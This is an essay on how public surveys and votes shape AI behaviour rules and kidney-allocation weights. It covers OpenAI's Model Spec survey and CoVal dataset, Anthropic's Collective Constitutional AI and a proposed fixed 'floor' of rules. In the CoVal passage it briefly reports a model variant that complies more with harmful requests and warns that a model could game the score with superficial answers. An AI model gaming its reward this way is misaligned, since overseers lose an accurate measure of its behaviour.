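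Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The ordinary algorithm and the new one each matched about 62% of patients. The ordinary algorithm's rate was about the same for every type of patient, while the new one matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular. Nearly all of the difference fell on pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Easier pairs usually found a match under either algorithm.

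The size of the scores hardly mattered. When the researchers kept the order but replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993, the results were almost the same. The gaps between scores can matter in principle. With the original scores, the most and least popular patients together have a higher total than the second and third (1.003 against 0.339), but with the nearly equal scores they have a lower one (1.993 against 1.997). Ties that depend on these gaps apparently had little effect in the simulations, which avoids much of the trouble with averaging people's strength of feeling, at least when a machine uses the average only to break ties.

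### Which attributes would the law allow?

Freedman and colleagues offered the study as a proof of concept and did not want any exchange to adopt their weights. A US exchange that adopted them would probably face legal problems over two of the three attributes.

| Attribute | Likely position in American law and policy |
|---|---|
| Age | Kidney policy already uses it to some extent, and it can help predict survival |
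| Drinking | Hospitals may not refuse treatment because of an alcohol use disorder |
| Skin cancer in remission | Probably a disability, so an exchange would need medical evidence that it makes a transplant less useful |

The rule on alcohol is in the same regulations as the one on value assessment, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) applies the alcohol rule to health care facilities that receive federal money. Many people who have five drinks a day have a disorder, though not all do. The survey described drinking before the diagnosis, because patients who keep drinking can't join the waiting list, so a low score for drinking looks more like a penalty for past behaviour than a prediction about the new kidney. HHS had objected to something similar in Oregon's rule on liver transplants.

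Since 2008, American disability law has covered a disease in remission if it would substantially limit a major life activity when active. Participants were not told how the cancer would affect a patient's survival, yet the cancer cut the most popular patient's score from 1 to 0.236. Using the score only to break ties would be a weak defence, because the rule on value assessment also forbids giving disabled people an unequal opportunity.

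### What the fitted weights leave out

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about similar choices between kidney patients. Half used thresholds or other rules that a simple weight can't represent. One participant cared a great deal about whether a patient had any dependents, but much less about whether they had one or two. Some counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, when they thought the danger of dying on dialysis became serious. Others cared about dependents only if the patient was young, since the children would then probably be young too.

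Suppose someone thinks a first dependent is worth five extra years of life and further dependents are worth nothing. A linear model might compromise by valuing each dependent at 2.5 years. If one patient has one dependent and another has none but would live four years longer, this person chooses the first patient and the model chooses the second. If one patient has two dependents and another has one but would live a year longer, the person chooses the second patient and the model chooses the first. The model gives dependents too little weight in the first case and too much in the second, so changing the weight can fix one error only by making the other worse.

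Freedman and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each of their eight patients a separate score. That won't work for a real exchange, where attributes have many values. If each of three attributes had ten values, there would be 1,000 kinds of patient and 499,500 pairs to compare.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about an attribute during the interview, which fits the instability that repeated surveys have found. Six were unsure of their judgements. Most thought AI could be useful for these decisions, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight. A sample of 20 is too small to show how common these views are, but it does show that some people don't reason as the models assume.

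The interviews also showed that participants had different reasons for the same preference. Some counted drinking or smoking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, while others thought patients should be held responsible for what they had done. Some cared about obesity because it makes surgery riskier, while others cared only if they thought the patient was to blame for it. A fitted weight combines these reasons into one number, but whether a hospital's choice is legal often depends on the reason for it. Researchers could ask people to explain each choice and discard answers based on reasons that the law forbids. But people may give a medical reason for a choice they made out of prejudice, so an exchange would still need doctors to check whether the attribute affects the transplant.

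## How do AI companies compare public judgement with their own rules?

Oregon needed federal permission to act on its survey, but chatbot companies write most of their own rules. When they survey the public, they compare people's judgements with rules they can change at any time.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two main kinds of rule in it. Hard rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb, apply whatever the user wants. Defaults apply until somebody asks for something else. For example, the model shouldn't insult people, but a user can ask to be made fun of.

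### OpenAI's 2025 survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people want different things from a chatbot, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt by their own preference and gave their reasons.

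Participants never commented on the Spec itself, so OpenAI tested whether they agreed with it by having a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four responses by how well they followed the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, the model matched people on nearly five of the six possible pairs, compared with three expected from guessing.

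Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, fairness, objectivity and not going beyond what the user asked for. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### How much does the 80% show?

The 80% measures agreement with GPT-5's reading of the Spec, which may differ from what OpenAI meant. OpenAI's example is the rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which readers could apply in many ways. OpenAI's staff know what they intended, but they can't rank hundreds of thousands of responses by hand.

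Suppose the ranker misapplies the Spec to one pair in ten. Each mistake turns an agreement with the public into a disagreement, or the reverse, so people's agreement with the intended rules could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

The mistakes may also inflate the agreement. OpenAI had trained the ranker on human preference data, and thinks this probably affects how it interprets the Spec. Where the Spec is vague, the ranker may pick the response that people tend to like. One way to check would be to have the same model rank the responses without seeing the Spec. If it still matched people nearly 80% of the time, we could learn very little about the Spec from that figure.

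OpenAI lists several other limits. The sample was small for a product used worldwide, and the company chose the prompts. People judged each response in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Participants sometimes disagreed with each other, so no single default could satisfy everyone. The responses also predate a change in how OpenAI's models handle risky requests.

### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

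OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether the ranker then agreed with people more often. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the reasons of millions of people.

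OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, reproduces one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording makes clear that this includes anything written for a broad audience, whatever topic, politician or party it concerns. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the public's input with several other improvements to the Spec in September 2025, without saying what each one was.

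According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI turned down two popular proposals:

- Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting.
- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted what it already intended, but that it needed more research and product work on safeguards first.

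The second disagreement is mainly about timing, but the first is a real conflict, and OpenAI has a good reason for refusing. Someone ranking a single persuasive message can't see the effect of a machine writing a different one for every voter in a country. They could like the message but oppose the practice, just as a driver in a simulator can swerve to spare a child without wanting the law to rank people by age.

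But that is also a reason to ask the same participants again. OpenAI could have explained the danger to them and surveyed them on the policy. It never checked any of its final proposals with them, including the ones it adopted.

### CoVal and the reasons behind the rankings

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published more of the survey's data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a second task in which, for each prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

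The full version of CoVal keeps all of the criteria, even when they contradict each other. A response earns points for each criterion it meets:

points = mean rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼.

The total is then divided by the highest total any response could get. The fourth root gives slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. If 16 people give a criterion an average of +5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. Participants didn't see the criteria that others had added, so each added criterion has only its author's rating. An author who rates their own criterion +10 therefore gives it as many points as the 16 people together.

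The other version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are supposed to be compatible. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants favoured a clear moral objection, but also a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds. CoVal-core omits both. Under its criteria, the chatbot should warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, make the business case for women leaders, and avoid encouraging men-only job adverts. These criteria are sensible, but the chatbot still has to either condemn the manager's plan or not, and CoVal-core no longer shows that people disagreed about this.

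Some criteria still conflict after the pruning. For a parent who wants to talk to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay, the core criteria require the model both to avoid expressing personal opinions and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5 Chat got full marks on both, although its suggested script left a blank for the family's beliefs and did not affirm that the relationships are equally legitimate, so the scoring evidently contains mistakes too.

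Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new responses to 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. Participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. Disagreement among participants limits this figure, because if people split 60 to 40 over two responses, even a perfect prediction of the majority's choice will match only 60% of them. The scores ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, which averaged each response's position and so amounts to a Borda count.

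On the original responses, however, the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on only 61% of pairs (58% for CoVal-core). GPT-5, using OpenAI's rules, had agreed with people about 80% of the time on responses from the same survey, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. The criteria may be a noisy record of what people want, and GPT-5 may recognise responses people like with or without the rules. That is a more likely explanation for the gap than a company's rules predicting people's choices better than criteria those people wrote and rated themselves.

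Hitzig and colleagues also scored five models from the GPT-5 family. All scored above 50%, and the lowest-scoring was an internal version that complies more often with harmful requests. The researchers warn against treating a higher score as better, because the score measures agreement with this particular crowd, and a model trained to raise it could learn to meet the criteria with long, superficial answers.

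### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trained its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles against which a model compares possible responses during training. In 2023, it trained a model on principles that came from the public. It ran this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that promotes public participation in decisions about technology.

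About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, used a website called Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. The organisers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or technically impossible. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote, and here it found two. To be chosen, a statement needed support in both. The measure of consensus multiplies the share of each group that agrees:

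consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees).

Suppose the first group contains 80% of participants and the second 20%. If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second agree with a statement, it has 80% support overall and a consensus score of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement that 65% of each group agrees with has less overall support but a higher score, 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42. Multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement therefore protects the smaller group better than a majority vote or a mean would.

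The drawback is that the public constitution doesn't address issues that divide people. Some participants wanted the model to put the common good ahead of individual rights, and others wanted the reverse. Neither statement was included, though users will still ask questions whose answers depend on which comes first.

The public constitution shared about half of its concepts and values with Anthropic's own. It placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described behaviour to promote more often than behaviour to avoid.

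The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, people found them equally helpful and harmless, and they reflected similar political views. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, particularly disability and physical appearance. This is encouraging because a common fear is that public input will make a model more prejudiced. But the public's statements had first been moderated and filtered by a consensus rule, so the result doesn't show what a simple majority vote would have produced.

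Anthropic used little of the experiment in its products. In 2024 it added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a long document about Claude's character and values. Anthropic's staff wrote the document with comments from outside experts and Claude models, but the public had no vote. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts the document's emphasis on virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules. Employees at both companies decide what these documents contain.

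### Who decides when they disagree?

OpenAI's survey didn't bind the company, and nobody outside OpenAI can force or block a change to the Spec. OpenAI says any employee may propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. The company also learns from outsiders through feedback forms, published criticism and surveys, and says it has made many changes as a result.

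The public also has the least influence over the rules that nobody can opt out of, where the argument for giving everyone a say is strongest. Since September 2025, the Spec has had five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. No user or developer can override a root rule. In the 2025 study, OpenAI said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the hierarchy. Participants therefore had the most say over defaults, which users can usually change anyway.

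There is a reasonable case for putting a company's highest rules above public judgement. Those rules deal with dangers such as weapons, and people who rank a few chatbot responses don't learn enough about those dangers to judge them well. However, the company's interests aren't the same as the public's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as one of three goals for its models. When a company turns down a popular proposal, outsiders can't easily tell whether the decision serves the public, the company or both.

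OpenAI has kept changing the Spec since the survey. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work.

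Mowshowitz found the hierarchy essentially unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root rules. But OpenAI had moved one rule, on controlling the side effects of the model's actions, from the root level to the user level, and had removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. People may well have views on all of these changes, but the release notes for the Spec's four updates between October 2025 and October 2026 don't mention a new public survey (the notes for the last update are reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*).

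Outsiders also have few standards for judging such documents. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists on how to write them.

### A fixed floor or rules that anyone can change

If public judgement did have real power over a company's rules, the company could let it change any of them. Alternatively, some rules could form a fixed floor, with the public deciding only what lies above it. Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan argue for a floor in *Position*, a June 2026 paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws". (An earlier paper with the same short title is about how researchers evaluate moral reasoning.)

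Their minimum standard has four parts: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The model's objective is competence, meaning that it should solve the user's problem, but it must stay accurate, honest and lawful. It can refuse if no response meets all three of these limits. For example, a model may help write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial.

Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan want plenty of variety. They think a model should adapt to local holidays and forms of address, and should vary its advice where people legitimately weigh things differently, such as how far to rely on family in old age.

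They don't think public opinion should guide everything, because majorities sometimes accept things that damage their own societies. In survey data they cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. They see this tolerance of bribery as a rational way to cope with bad institutions, but a chatbot that helped people arrange bribes would make those institutions harder to change. Many of these respondents would presumably prefer to live without corruption. The table shows how the two designs would treat some examples.

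| What a user wants | Public can change any rule | Kazeev and Phan's floor |
|---|---|---|
| Local forms of address | Public decides | Public decides |
| Advice on caring for elderly parents | Public decides | Public decides |
| Help with bribing an official | Allowed if most people accept it | Forbidden |
| Political messages tailored to each voter | Public decides | Allowed if honest and lawful, unless a separate safety rule forbids it |
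| Advice on smacking a child | Public decides | Must be accurate about the harm, but smacking is often lawful |

The last two rows show where the proposal is weakest. Kazeev and Phan leave room for further safety limits on lawful but harmful responses, and whoever sets those limits would decide questions like the one about political targeting. They also want the floor to stop a model from endorsing caste segregation or hostility to gay people. It isn't clear that it would, because a model can describe a discriminatory custom accurately, honestly and competently. They cite a figure of 67 countries where same-sex relationships are a crime, and there the lawfulness requirement may even favour hostility to gay people.

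They answer that they use "the rule of law" to mean predictable and impartial rules, not obedience to every statute. But a government can enforce an unjust law predictably. A minimum standard that reliably protects minorities needs an explicit principle of equal treatment, like the German ban on distinguishing between crash victims by personal features.

Adding a principle of equal treatment makes it harder to answer the main objection to a floor, which is that whoever writes it holds the power, since nobody else can vote its rules away. Kazeev and Phan reply that each of their four parts can be checked against something other than people's preferences: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the model represents as true, and lawfulness against how predictably officials apply the rules. Equal treatment has no such benchmark. Its supporters have to defend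 it with moral arguments, and people who reject those arguments will say that the authors have imposed their own values.

Even the original four parts leave a lot to the authors, who decide which benchmarks count. Kazeev and Phan accept that how strictly a model enforces honesty will depend partly on what users tolerate. They want companies to publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Publication would help, but a company could still decline to act on a challenge.

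A company that lets the public change any rule still has this power if it designs the survey, as OpenAI did. Under this design, a majority can also vote away a minority's protection. Fixing some rules in advance can prevent that, but any mistake in those rules then stays in place, however many people object.

A floor seems the better choice if it is short and someone other than its authors can amend it. In many national constitutions, a legislature or the voters can change even the basic rules, but only by a larger majority or after a delay. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution with case law. To make the comparison fit, it could give a citizens' panel a vote on changes to the root rules, perhaps requiring a two-thirds majority to remove a protection and a simple majority to add one. The panel would need to hear the evidence on risks such as political targeting before voting,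 and someone independent of the company would have to choose the panel's members.
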